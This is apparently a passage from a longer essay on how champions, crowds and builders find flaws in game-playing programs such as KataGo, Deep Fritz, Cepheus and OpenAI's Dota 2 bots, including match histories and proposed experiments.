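A researcher needs to know the right move to locate a mistake. In chess, computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces. Haque and colleagues tested a 2021 version of Leela on endings with three, four and five pieces, and counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Search removed most but not all of the network's mistakes in the four-piece endings. In one position, two king moves win and a third only draws, and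 Leela needed 12,000 simulations to stop choosing the drawing move.

Nobody can build such tables for Go, where the board fills up instead of emptying. But mathematicians have composed endgame puzzles in which the remaining fights don't affect one another. A solver can analyse each fight separately and combine the results to find every winning move. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used 22 of these puzzles, all of which White wins by half a point with perfect play. They also tested modified versions that the solver could handle, and many positions from further on in the play. With a strong network, KataGo found a correct move this often:

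| Positions | Number | Network alone | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified puzzles | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfectly played games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one puzzle | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier, partly because many of their positions have several winning moves.

More search did not reliably help. As the researchers increased the search to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo never chose the only winning move even with about 200,000 visits, and it estimated White's chance of winning at around a third in a position that White wins by force. In another, it found a winning move after 1,600 visits and later switched to a losing one. Husna and Müller trace many of the errors to long corridors of territory with similar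 values. The network hasn't learned which corridor is worth slightly more, and it often chooses a simple capture that gains slightly less.

KataGo also played against the solver from 120 positions in which White wins with perfect play. The solver won all 120 games as White. KataGo, playing White from the same positions, won 109 and lost 11.

These are proven mistakes, so nobody can dismiss them as a matter of style or as moves too deep for people to understand. They are systematic in a limited sense, because anyone who sets up the position can make KataGo repeat the mistake. But an opponent would have to reach one of these endings in a real game with the score level to within a point, and KataGo is usually far ahead of a human by then. The method also covers only positions a solver can handle, which excludes the middle-game ring fights that have beaten KataGo.

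### Testing whether a program agrees with itself

Even when nobody knows the correct evaluation of a position, a tester can compare a program's evaluations of two equivalent positions. If they are inconsistent, at least one is wrong. For example, if White and Black swap pieces and it becomes the other side's turn, the advantage should change sides and stay the same size. A chess position without pawns should keep its value when the tester rotates the board, provided neither side can castle.

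*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reviews such tests of chess programs. Méndez and colleagues ran several on Stockfish, using more than 40,000 positions, and found every kind of discrepancy they looked for. Martin and colleagues reproduced these results but found that Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched more deeply. For each position, they could find a depth beyond which the discrepancies disappeared. The original tests may therefore have measured mainly what a shallow search misses.

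Fluri and colleagues ran four checks on Stockfish and Leela, and both programs failed all four. One check compares the program's estimate before and after its recommended move. If the move is as good as the program rated it, the estimate should hardly change.

Hu and colleagues asked similar questions of six language models from 2025, which are far weaker at chess. No model's evaluations agreed to within the value of three pawns, a loose standard, on more than 10.6% of 500 pairs of rotated positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate of the six on the other tests but not the most consistent, so accuracy and consistency don't always go together.

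Consistency tests take little computation and need only the program's output, but they miss any mistake the program makes consistently. If KataGo evaluates a doomed ring as safe, it will probably evaluate the mirror image the same way. It also averages its network's outputs over rotated and reflected copies of the board, which smooths out such differences. The check on recommended moves would do better, because KataGo's confidence often collapsed within a move or two of losing the ring. A tester would still need a game with a ring in it, and such games were very rare until the adversary began to produce them.

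### A poker program with a proven limit

Researchers have measured a poker program's weakness against every possible opponent. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta published Cepheus, which plays two-player limit hold'em. Players in this version can't choose how much to bet, so the game has only about $3 \times 10^{14}$ decision points. Cepheus's strategy is a table that gives the probability of each action at each decision point.

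With the table, the researchers could calculate the best response exactly. They worked backwards from the end of the hand. At each decision, they chose the action that would earn an opponent the most on average, given the cards Cepheus might hold and how it would have played each of them up to that point. They found that a perfect opponent would win an average of 0.000986 big blinds per hand.

Luck in this game varies the result of a hand by about 5 big blinds, as a standard deviation. By the formula used for the Libratus match, a perfect opponent would need about

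$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 5}{0.000986}\right)^2 \approx 103 \text{ million}$$

hands before the expected winnings reached twice their standard deviation. At 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day, that would take more than 117 years.

This shows more than any match could, because the figure holds even for an opponent who has memorised the whole table. The researchers didn't need to understand why Cepheus plays as it does to calculate the figure. They did need to visit every decision in the game, which nobody can do in no-limit hold'em.

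## Whether the terms of access decide the result

Nobody can check every decision in chess or Go, so a human tester has to look for flaws by playing. Lee Sedol had no copy of AlphaGo to practise against, so he had to look for them during his match. Four matches that the chess champions Garry Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik played against programs between 1997 and 2006 give some idea of how much a copy helps, because their rules on practice varied widely.

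### Kasparov against Deep Blue

Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the first game, then won three and drew two, so he seems to have learned how to play the machine during the match. He lost the rematch in New York in May 1997 3.5–2.5.

By then his experience was out of date, because IBM had improved the chips, added chess knowledge and doubled the speed to about 200 million positions per second, according to ChessBase's *Garry Kasparov begs to differ* (2002). Kasparov had no access to the new machine or its games. The rules also let IBM change the program between games, and the team said it had done so to deal with weaknesses that appeared during the match. Like the professionals who later faced Libratus and its overnight repairs, Kasparov couldn't assume that a mistake he saw one day would still be there the next.

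The two sides also argued about Deep Blue's logs, the records of what it had calculated before each move. In game 2 it passed up a chance to win material and made a quiet move that left Kasparov no counterplay. He suspected that a person had intervened, and he asked to see the logs. IBM refused during the match but published them later. IBM had a good reason to refuse even if nobody had cheated, because the logs would have helped Kasparov see what Deep Blue misjudged.

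IBM turned down another match and dismantled Deep Blue, so there is no way to test whether Kasparov could have beaten that version after a month of practice.

In 2003 Kasparov played the Israeli program Deep Junior under rules that met some of his complaints, printed in full in ChessBase's *Man vs Computer* (2003). He was entitled to a working copy of the program from its latest official competition or from six months before the match, whichever was more recent. After each game, Deep Junior's team had to give the arbiter the log and a copy of the program it had used. But the officials kept both confidential, and the team could change anything between games, so Kasparov could practise only against an old version. The match ended 3–3, according to FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003).

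### What Kramnik received before Bahrain

Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov in 2000, played an eight-game match in Bahrain in October 2002 against Deep Fritz, a program sold by the German company ChessBase. He would receive $1 million if he won the match, $800,000 if he drew and $600,000 if he lost (Newborn 2011, *2002*).

Kasparov thought the terms had decided the match in advance. Because Kramnik would get a copy of the program to prepare with, Kasparov said that any result except "a convincing win" would be unacceptable.

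Accounts of how long Kramnik had the copy range from a few days to several months. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kramnik versus Deep Fritz 2002* gives the longest estimate, stating that ChessBase had to freeze the code several months before the match and give Kramnik exactly that version. The news report it cites doesn't mention this. Six months before the match, Matthias Wüllenweber of ChessBase wrote in the company's *Vladimir Kramnik on Man vs Machine and world championships* (2002) that Kramnik would get the program a month in advance, but this was only a plan.

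Some of the confusion may come from an earlier date for the match. The organisers first scheduled it for October 2001 but postponed it after the attacks of 11 September. They had already sent Kramnik's assistant a copy of Fritz that August, as they explained in *BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions* (Laight, 2001). But Fritz improved a great deal over the following year.

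The best source is Kramnik himself, who said immediately after the match that he had "a few days to see this new program" and could tell it was much better than the old one (Greengard, 2002, *Mig talks to Kramnik*). Two later recollections roughly agree. In *20 years ago*, Kohlmeyer (2022), who reported from Bahrain, describes two weeks of preparation in Germany with two assistants, and a ChessBase article mentions a week of practice against Fritz. Kramnik therefore probably had the final version for between a few days and two weeks. He had also been studying earlier versions since the summer of 2001.

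ChessBase couldn't rewrite the program during the match, but it could change how Fritz opened each game. Chess programs start from an opening book, a stored collection of moves that they play without calculating. Under the 2001 rules, the team could choose which openings Fritz preferred and add up to ten ply (single moves by one side) between games. The arbiter could check that the rest of the program was unchanged by testing whether it still gave the same answers to a set of positions.

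### The match in Bahrain

Kramnik mostly learned from his practice what wouldn't work. Players had often beaten programs by keeping the position quiet and preparing an attack too slowly for the search to detect. When he tried this in some fast training games, Fritz handled it well. He spent the rest of his practice playing out positions for perhaps 20 moves to see what Fritz did. He decided to play normal chess, and said he hadn't prepared most of the openings that came up.

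However, he found that he could outplay Fritz in certain endgames that depended on long-term planning. The quickest way to reach one is to exchange queens, the most powerful pieces, which removes many of the sudden tactics that programs calculate so well. The moves of the eight games show how often he managed it:

| Game | Kramnik's colour | Queens exchanged | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
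| 1 | Black | Move 8 | 28 | Draw |
| 2 | White | Move 8 | 56 | Kramnik won |
| 3 | Black | Move 9 | 51 | Kramnik won |
| 4 | White | Move 19 | 41 | Draw |
| 5 | Black | Never | 35 | Fritz won |
| 6 | White | Move 33 | 34 | Fritz won |
| 7 | Black | Never | 28 | Draw |
| 8 | White | Never | 21 | Draw |

Fritz was the first to capture a queen in each of the first four games. Kramnik only had to aim for openings in which trading queens was a natural move.

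In Game 1, Fritz also failed to predict that its extra pawn would be useless in a blocked position where its king couldn't get through. ChessBase's *The Berlin Wall Holds. Short Draw in Game 1* (2002) describes this as a clear flaw that the team couldn't repair during the match.

Kramnik led 3–1 after four games. ChessBase's *Fritz Tries a New Twist and Earns a Draw in Game 4* (2002) reports that Frans Morsch, Fritz's main programmer, said the team had learned to avoid closed positions and, whenever possible, queen exchanges. The team used the two rest days to prepare different openings. Kohlmeyer describes Fritz as "better programmed" after the break, but ChessBase's report on the last game credits opening preparation, which was all the rules allowed. Fritz was presumably still weak in those endgames, but Kramnik no longer reached them. He said afterwards that the team had recognised this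 weakness and "switched", and that he then had trouble getting the positions he wanted.

In game 5 Fritz put Kramnik under pressure for hours. He had 15 minutes left for six moves when he made what ChessBase's *SHOCKER! Iceman Kramnik loses game 5* (2002) calls the worst blunder of his career. In game 6 he had a clear advantage even though the queens were still on the board, according to ChessBase's *Deep Fritz wins game six to equalise* (2002). He then sacrificed a knight for an attack, thinking "let's have some fun, I'm in the lead". Fritz defended perfectly and won. Two short draws made the final score 4–4.

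The openings may not explain all of this. If the eight results had come in random order, both of Kramnik's wins would have fallen in the first half and both losses in the second about 9% of the time. Kohlmeyer blames Kramnik's mistakes on the heat and his growing tiredness, and Kramnik himself chose to sacrifice the knight. But Kramnik and Morsch, who were on opposing sides in the match, both thought the exchange of queens mattered.

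Kramnik might also have saved game 6. According to ChessBase, analysis the next day showed that he had resigned in a position he could have defended. Kramnik thought that the position was lost against perfect play, but that a computer might not have found the win because it misjudged the fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break through. The position resembles the blocked one that Fritz had misjudged in game 1. A player who had spent weeks testing such positions against a copy of the program would have had a good reason to play on.

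### The rematch in Bonn

Kramnik had much better access when he played Deep Fritz again in Bonn in 2006. ChessPro's *Kramnik* gives the rules. ChessBase had to deliver the final version of the program by 1 October, almost eight weeks before the first game. After that it could correct only bugs, such as crashes or obvious errors, and had to demonstrate each change to Kramnik's team on a test position. His team could also copy the program directly from the playing machine at any point during the match.

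During each game, a screen showed Kramnik Fritz's opening book, including its preferred moves, while the program was still playing from it. After each game, he received a printout of Fritz's evaluations, the moves it had expected and the time it had taken. IBM had refused to show Kasparov this kind of record.

Kramnik lost two games, drew four and won none. FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) records the final score as 4–2 to the program.

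Friedel (2022), in *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*, writes that Kramnik and his assistants had received the latest version of Fritz many months in advance to look for weaknesses, though the rules guaranteed the final version only from October. Kramnik was also playing Veselin Topalov for the world title until 13 October. In ChessBase's *Kramnik*, an interview from before the match, he said he had found "a few tiny weaknesses" and that Fritz had won most of their training games, which they played at a faster pace.

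This work may have helped in Game 1. Friedel reprints an analysis by the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who thought Kramnik was gambling at move 18 that Fritz would not exchange its bishop for his knight. Fritz kept the bishop, which Seirawan considered a mistake that gave Kramnik excellent winning chances. Fritz still rated the position as about equal. But Kramnik missed the win that Seirawan saw at move 30, and the game was drawn.

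In game 2 he had a drawn position but overlooked a checkmate in one move. The mistake had nothing to do with his preparation, but it left him a point behind going into the last game. If he had drawn game 2 and the other results had stayed the same, he would still have lost the match by a point.

The weakness Kramnik had exploited in Bahrain had also become much harder to use. The Washington Times (2006) reported that Fritz was extremely good in the quiet positions he kept aiming for. Wüllenweber said the ChessBase team had skipped recent computer tournaments to prepare for Kramnik, because a human opponent, unlike other programs, might lock up the pawns and leave Fritz without a plan.

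| Match | What the player had beforehand | What the builders could change between games | Player's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov v Deep Blue, 1997 | His own games against the 1996 version | The whole program | Lost 2.5–3.5 |
| Kramnik v Deep Fritz, 2002 | The final version for days or perhaps two weeks, and older versions for over a year | Opening choices | Drew 4–4 |
| Kasparov v Deep Junior, 2003 | An older version | The whole program | Drew 3–3 |
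| Kramnik v Deep Fritz, 2006 | The final version for almost eight weeks | Opening choices and bugs | Lost 2–4 |

Kasparov's prediction about Bahrain was clearly wrong, because having a copy of the program didn't give Kramnik an easy win. If access alone decided these matches, Kramnik would have done best in Bonn, where he had the most access.

### Practice games in the Arimaa Challenge

The Arimaa Challenge let people practise year after year. Omar Syed, a computer engineer, designed the board game Arimaa to be easy for people to learn but hard for computers. Players use a chess set and have thousands of possible moves on most turns. Syed offered about $10,000 to the first program that beat strong human players in an official match.

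Before each match, the public could play the leading programs online, so the people defending the prize could practise and study other players' games. Regular players used the term "bot bashing" for repeatedly beating a program by exploiting its habits.

The humans won every match from 2004 to 2014. In 2015 they lost to Sharp, a program by David Wu, who later created KataGo. Sharp won seven of its nine games against three defenders, and Wu took the prize.

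People could also practice against the programs before the matches in earlier years, so a change in access can't explain the 2015 result. Sharp was much stronger than its predecessors, and practice wasn't enough to make up for that. The earlier matches don't show that practice was decisive either, since the best humans were probably better at Arimaa than the programs even without it.

### Why a copy should help

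There are still good reasons to expect a copy of the program to help. Trying a doubtful idea in Bahrain put one of eight games at risk, and the difference between drawing and losing the match was $200,000. At home, a player can lose as many games as they like. They can also return to the position before a mistake and try something else, which shows more quickly whether the idea was bad or just badly played.

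The player doesn't need the same hardware. The organisers of the Bahrain match pointed out that Kramnik could imitate a faster computer by running a slower one for longer on each move.

If the program always makes the same move in the same position, a player can also find one winning game and repeat it. In 2001 the Kasparov Chess website published questions about what would stop Kramnik's team from finding hundreds of wins and repeating eight of them in the match, and whether amateurs far below grandmaster level could beat the top programs the same way. The organisers replied that a repeat "might work once", after which the Fritz team could switch to another opening.

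Even a little randomness makes such a repeat unlikely. Suppose a program repeats its earlier choice with probability $r$ at each move. The chance that it follows an old game for $n$ of its own moves is

$$r^n$$

Over 40 moves, that is about 45% if $r = 0.98$, but 1.5% if $r = 0.9$. Wüllenweber said that details such as the size of the hash table, where a program stores positions it has already examined, changed the program's play enough to prevent an opponent from preparing move by move. The rules in Bonn allowed ChessBase to keep that size secret from Kramnik.

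A player also learns very little about a program by repeating a won game, because the first win may have been a fluke. To find a systematic failure, the player must work out which features of the game caused the mistake and reproduce them from a different start. Kramnik came closer to this in Bahrain, where he reached endgames without queens from four different openings. Nobody knows whether he could have kept winning them, because the team stopped him from reaching more.

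This makes the builders' freedom to make changes during the match as important as the player's access before it. ChessBase could make Kramnik's discovery much less useful without repairing Fritz's endgame play. If the builders can change the whole program, as OpenAI did between matches with its bot for the computer game Dota 2, the player's copy may no longer match the opponent.

### An experiment that would settle it

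The effect of access is hard to isolate in the chess matches because too much else changed between them. Kasparov and Kramnik had different styles, and they faced three different programs. Fritz examined about 3.5 million positions a second in Bahrain and at least 8 million in Bonn, so Kramnik faced a stronger opponent when he had better access. Each match was also so short that one blunder could change the result.

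A proper experiment would use one program, frozen along with its opening book. The researchers would pair players of similar strength and choose at random which member of each pair received a copy. For a month, the players without a copy would practise against a different program for as many hours as their partners practised against the copy, so that the experiment measures the benefit of studying this particular opponent and not the benefit of extra training. Everyone would then play the same number of games against the frozen program, with the same prize for each win.

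The program would need to be weak enough for people to win sometimes. Today's best chess and Go programs would beat nearly everyone in both groups, so the researchers would have to limit the program's search or give the players a head start.

They would also need far more games than any of these matches provided. Suppose players win 10% of their games without a copy and 30% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of games in each group would have to be about

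$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.7)}{(0.3 - 0.1)^2} \approx 59$$

This calculation treats every game as independent, but someone who finds a flaw will probably win several games with it. If each person plays ten games and the correlation between two games by the same person is 0.2, the number of games needed in each group rises to about 165, or 17 players.

The researchers should count the flaws players find as well as the games they win. They could ask each player to describe in writing any mistake they think they can make the program repeat, then give the description to someone who has never played it. If that person can produce the same mistake from a normal start, the first player has found a systematic failure, even if that player was too weak to win a game by exploiting it.

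## Whether skill or the number of attempts matters more

Kramnik had weeks to study Deep Fritz before their match in Bonn, but he and his assistants could test only the ideas that occurred to them. A large crowd would try more ideas, although most of its members would play much worse. OpenAI let both professionals and the public play its two Dota 2 programs, so the results give some idea of which weaknesses each group is good at finding.

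In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along three lanes between the bases, past towers that defend each side. Players earn gold by killing creeps and spend it on items that strengthen their heroes. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

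### The one-on-one bot of 2017

OpenAI's first program played a shorter version with one hero on each side, in which a player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower. It learned mostly by self-play. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists its results against professionals that August, during which the team kept improving it:

| Date | Opponent | Opponent's rating | Bot's wins and losses |
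|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Blitz, a former professional | 6,200 | 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt | 8,500 | 2–1 |
| 7 August | CC&C | 8,900 | 3–0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy | 10,000 | 10–0 |
| 10 August | SumaiL | 8,300 | 6–0 |
| 11 August | Dendi, a former world champion | 7,300 | 2–0 |

For comparison, 99.99% of Dota 2 players had a rating below 7,500.

Pajkatt won his game by buying a magic wand, an item that restores health, unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight and then healed himself. The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but OpenAI had trained it with only a few dozen approved sets of items, and it had never met an opponent with an early wand. The team added Pajkatt's purchases to the approved sets and kept training the bot.

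The professionals were poor judges of who else would find a flaw. All three of the bot's opponents on 7 August expected SumaiL, the top one-on-one player, to work out how to beat it, and Arteezy, who lost ten games to it on 9 August, thought SumaiL could. SumaiL lost six games in a row and called the bot unbeatable. He then went 2–1, presumably in his favour, against the 9 August version. According to Entrepreneur, Dendi was sure that someone could beat the bot, but said he would "need much more tries for that".

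The public soon had those tries. At The International, Dota 2's world championship, visitors played over 1,000 games against the bot and could use any trick they liked. Dot Esports reports that anyone who won received a decorative costume for their hero, and that non-professionals had claimed all 50 costumes by the end of the day. OpenAI sorted the successful exploits into three kinds:

1. Creep pulling. The player got the bot's creeps to chase their hero as soon as they appeared, and kept doing this until dozens were following it around the map. The bot's tower was eventually worn down and fell.

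2. A fast start. The player bought two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, which gave them a big advantage in speed at the beginning. They used it to kill the bot once, and then had to turn that lead into another kill.

3. Early razes. A raze is a spell that strikes a small area at a fixed distance. By landing three to five of them in quick succession, a player could kill the bot before it had gained a level.

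According to OpenAI, only the early razes required a lot of skill. The players who managed them had ratings between 6,000 and 7,000, lower than those of five of the six professionals in the table. Hypertext (2017) reports that one prize winner told other players the general strategy was to win by taking the first tower, which suggests that creep pulling was popular.

The clearest difference between the crowd and the professionals is that the crowd played more than 30 times as many games. Their win rates don't show that the crowd understood the bot better. The crowd won 50 of about 1,000 games, or 5%, and the professionals won 1 of the 27 games in the table, or almost 4%. If SumaiL won two of his three extra games, the professionals won 3 of 30, or 10%. Visitors may have won more games after the prizes ran out, but as the AI researcher Irpan (2019) points out in *OpenAI Finals*, they also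 faced an older version of the bot.

The visitors were also playing for a free costume, so they had no reason to care how their tactics looked. A professional on stage wants to show that they can outplay the bot, and leading a crowd of creeps around the map doesn't look like good Dota.

### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI's second program, OpenAI Five, controlled a whole team of five heroes. It lost both its games against top players in August 2018 (OpenAI, *The International 2018*, 2018). After much more training, it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. It had also beaten three other professional teams 2–0 in private, according to Irpan, which made its record against professionals that year 8–0.

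N0tail, one of OG's players, still thought his team would win at least one game if they played five more, and would win "very very reliably" if they played 50. The eight losses don't rule this out, because a team with a 20% chance of winning each game would lose eight in a row about 17% of the time.

OpenAI then opened the program to everyone from the evening of 18 April until midnight on 21 April. Irpan predicted that "scale is going to matter more than skill", because one of the thousands of teams would probably stumble on a cheap trick. The teams all played the same frozen copy, which didn't learn from their games, as nadipity, a member of OpenAI's Dota team, confirmed on Reddit. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report what happened when 3,193 teams tried to beat it:

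| Result | Games |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Five won a game that both sides played out | 4,075 |
| The human team abandoned the game | 3,140 |
| The human team won | 42 |
| Total | 7,257 |

OpenAI announced a win rate of 99.4%, which counts every abandoned game as a win for the program. Leaving these games out gives a slightly lower figure:

$$\frac{4075 + 3140}{7257} \approx 99.4\% \qquad\qquad \frac{4075}{4075 + 42} \approx 99.0\%$$

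The AI's 99.4% win rate is probably a fair measure of its strength, since people mostly quit games they were losing. But some teams quit right after both sides had chosen their heroes, and those games couldn't reveal a flaw because nobody played them. Humans won one in 173 of all the games, but one in 98 of those that both sides played to the end.

Human players needed 459 games and just over six hours to get their first win, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The winner was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. Players shared what they had learned on Reddit and the chat service Discord. Vice's *We Will Win* quotes the Swedish player Wagamama encouraging them: "They are not learning, but we humans are."

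One team won ten games in a row. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how they did it:

- They avoided large fights and attacked along separate lanes, a tactic called split-pushing.
- They killed the program's creeps before the creeps could reach their base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the program's heroes could not break through.
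- They made their heroes invisible to attack buildings and then escape, which the program had not learned to handle.
- They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the Ancient was exposed, they destroyed it quickly, because the program was slow to defend it.

This was a systematic failure. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win its next ten only once in 1,024 attempts. The plan also made sense given how the program had trained. A member of OpenAI's team said in the Reddit discussion that its five heroes coordinated incredibly well in fights, so a sensible opponent would avoid fighting them together. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Vice that people won by never giving the program a fair fight and by exploiting all its weaknesses. Some of these weaknesses came from parts OpenAI had written by hand, such as the rules for buying items.

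The other 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once. Those teams may have won through good play or luck, without exploiting any particular flaw in the AI.

Sharing ideas online doesn't seem to have helped the other teams much. When Vice published its report, humans had won 9 of 1,932 games, or 0.47%, and nobody had won twice in a row. Humans won 33 of the remaining 5,325 games, but if we leave out the team that won ten, the rate was about 0.43%. Weaker teams may have joined later, which would hide some improvement, but an easy trick would have caused a sudden rise in wins, and there was none.

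During the test, Brockman asked whether top teams could learn to beat the program consistently and whether people could find exploits that worked even for low-ranked teams. Afterwards he concluded that nobody had found "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-written game programs. He said this gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future AI systems robust and hard to subvert.

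The results support him on easy exploits. GamesBeat reports that the 115 players who beat the program had an average rating of 6,500, and 63% of them held Dota 2's highest rank, Immortal. But one team learned to beat it consistently in less than four days, without a copy to study. Irpan was right that someone would find a weakness, but unlike in 2017, the crowd's size didn't make up for a lack of skill.

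OG never got to play their 50 games. At 45 minutes each, the games would have taken about 38 hours, roughly half the time the public test was open.

### The arithmetic of discovery

Suppose that ordinary play runs into a particular flaw with probability $q$ in each game. The chance that the flaw appears at least once in $n$ games is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

For a flaw that appears in one game in 1,000, this gives:

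| Number of games | Chance that the flaw appears |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 30, as the professionals played in 2017 | 3% |
| 1,000, as the public played in 2017 | 63% |
| 7,257, as the public played in 2019 | 99.9% |

One in 1,000 is a realistic figure for a serious flaw. David Wu estimates that the rings KataGo misjudges are rarer than that in ordinary games.

An expert can steer a game toward a suspected flaw instead of waiting for it to appear by chance. Lee Sedol, for example, got AlphaGo to repeat an opening from three days earlier. Suppose an expert suspects that a program handles some kind of position badly and can reach such a position in 20% of games. The chance of reaching it at least once in ten games is then $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. Ordinary players would need about 2,200 games to have the same chance of running into it.

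However, this assumes that the expert suspects the right kind of position. If the probability of that is $h$, the chance of exposing the flaw falls to

$$h\left[1 - (1 - s)^n\right]$$

If the expert's suspicion is right 5% of the time ($h = 5\%$), ten games give the expert a 4.5% chance. That is better than ten games of ordinary play, but much worse than the crowd's 63% chance over 1,000 games. To match the crowd, the expert's suspicion would have to be right about 71% of the time.

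More games help only up to a point. If an expert's idea about the flaw has a 5% chance of being right, testing it for 300 games can't raise the expert's chance of finding the flaw above 5%. But 30 experts who each played ten games, with independent ideas that were each 5% likely to be right, would have about a 75% chance between them. In practice, professionals learn from each other and watch the same tournaments, so their ideas overlap and the chance would be lower.

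The crowd's figures are also too high, because they include games in which the flaw appears but nobody notices it. If a player recognises the program's mistake only one time in ten, the chance of a discovery in 1,000 games drops from 63% to about 10%. The flaw may also never appear if the player loses too quickly. Both problems are worse for weak players, so a million games by beginners may be less likely to expose a flaw than the formula suggests.

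SumaiL, an expert player, pointed out to OpenAI that its Dota 2 bot had learned to cast its raze spells from where the opponent couldn't see it. A magic wand gains power when an enemy casts a spell in view, so the bot was keeping its opponent's wand from charging. OpenAI's team hadn't known about this rule. The habit was a strength, but a player who can explain such a habit could probably explain a mistake too.

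### What champions and crowds each contribute

Two programs for Honor of Kings, a Chinese mobile game similar to Dota 2, also played professionals and the public. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a program that plays one-on-one, and *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes one that controls a team of five.

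| Program | Professionals' wins | Public's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Dota 2, one-on-one, 2017 | 1 of 27, or probably 3 of 30 with SumaiL's extra games | At least 50 of over 1,000, against an older version |
| Honor of Kings, one-on-one, 2019 | 1 of 16 | 4 of 2,100 |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | 0 of 8 | 42 of 7,257 |
| Honor of Kings, teams of five, 2020 | 2 of 42 | 14,767 of 642,047 |

In both Honor of Kings tests, the professionals won a larger share of their games than the public did, but they played so few games that the size of the gap is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the professionals' win rate against the 2020 program is about 0.6% to 16%, which includes the public's 2.3%.

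The public won far more games, but those 14,767 wins could have come from one flaw, hundreds of flaws, or good play alone. OpenAI's 2017 event was more useful because the team worked out how people had won and identified three exploits.

Champions are most useful for finding flaws that appear only after a long, close game or that take precise play to exploit. Crowds are better at finding flaws exposed by tactics that look pointless to a trained player, such as creep pulling, and are more likely to include the rare person with an unusual idea. Only one of the 3,193 teams that played OpenAI Five won ten games in a row. If OpenAI had invited eight of those teams at random, the chance of including that one would have been 0.25%. Even if it had known which 29 teams would win a game and invited eight of those, the chance would have been 28%.

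To measure skill and numbers separately, researchers could freeze a one-on-one program and have four groups play 1,000 games each:

| | Few people, many games each | Many people, few games each |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 20 people, 50 games each | 200 people, 5 games each |
| Ordinary players | 20 people, 50 games each | 200 people, 5 games each |

The groups would not share ideas, and everyone would get the same reward for each new flaw that a stranger could reproduce from their description. Comparing the rows would show how much skill matters, and the columns would show whether it is better to give a few people time to learn the program or to bring in more people. The researchers should also record the lowest-rated player who can carry out each exploit, since a flaw is less dangerous if only a champion can use it.

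The overlap between the groups would give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching some animals, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If the professionals find $a$ flaws, the ordinary players find $b$, and $c$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{ab}{c}$$

If professionals found 6 flaws and ordinary players found 10, with 3 found by both, the estimated total would be 20. The players would have found 13 different flaws, leaving about 7 undiscovered. This assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the groups search independently. But both groups would tend to find the easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate would also miss flaws that neither group had any real chance of finding. KataGo's trouble with rings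 might have been one of these before a machine learned to exploit it.

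## What builders find in their own testing

By the time a champion or the public plays a program, its builders have usually run far more games with it than any outside player will. Before the match in Seoul, DeepMind knew that AlphaGo had a serious flaw and roughly how often it appeared, but couldn't remove it in time or predict when it would appear next.

### What the tests consist of

Builders mostly test a program by having it play, and the easiest opponent to arrange is an earlier version of the same program. They rate each version from many such matches to see whether a change helped. They can also test it against other people's programs. Google's *AlphaGo* reports that AlphaGo lost one of 500 games against the other leading Go programs, which corresponds to a lead of about 1,080 Elo points.

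Some builders add opponents with known faults. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that trains against a league of its strongest past versions, other frozen copies of itself, and simple players designed to be too aggressive or too cautious. A new version replaces the league's weakest member if it has a higher rating. Choosing members by rating keeps the league strong, but it would quickly drop a specialist like the adversary that beats KataGo, because that adversary loses to almost everyone else.

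Team members and invited players can also test a program by playing against it. Early in the AlphaGo project, DeepMind's researchers bet on whether the network, without any tree search, could beat a strong amateur who had joined the team, and it did. The team behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, measured it against a player rated about 5,000. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, recalls in his episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that he then expected AlphaStar to lose 5–0 to Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a much stronger professional, but it won 5–0.

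Internal tests can rank a program's versions well and still give a poor estimate of its strength against humans. Chris Maddison, one of AlphaGo's researchers, says in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that it is hard to trust results against other programs until a person plays the program. Before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016, the team's only firm evidence of how it played against professionals was its 5–0 win over the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. Professionals who studied those games gave AlphaGo a 5–10% chance of winning each game against Lee, but it had improved a great deal by March.

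### How a program can improve and keep a gap

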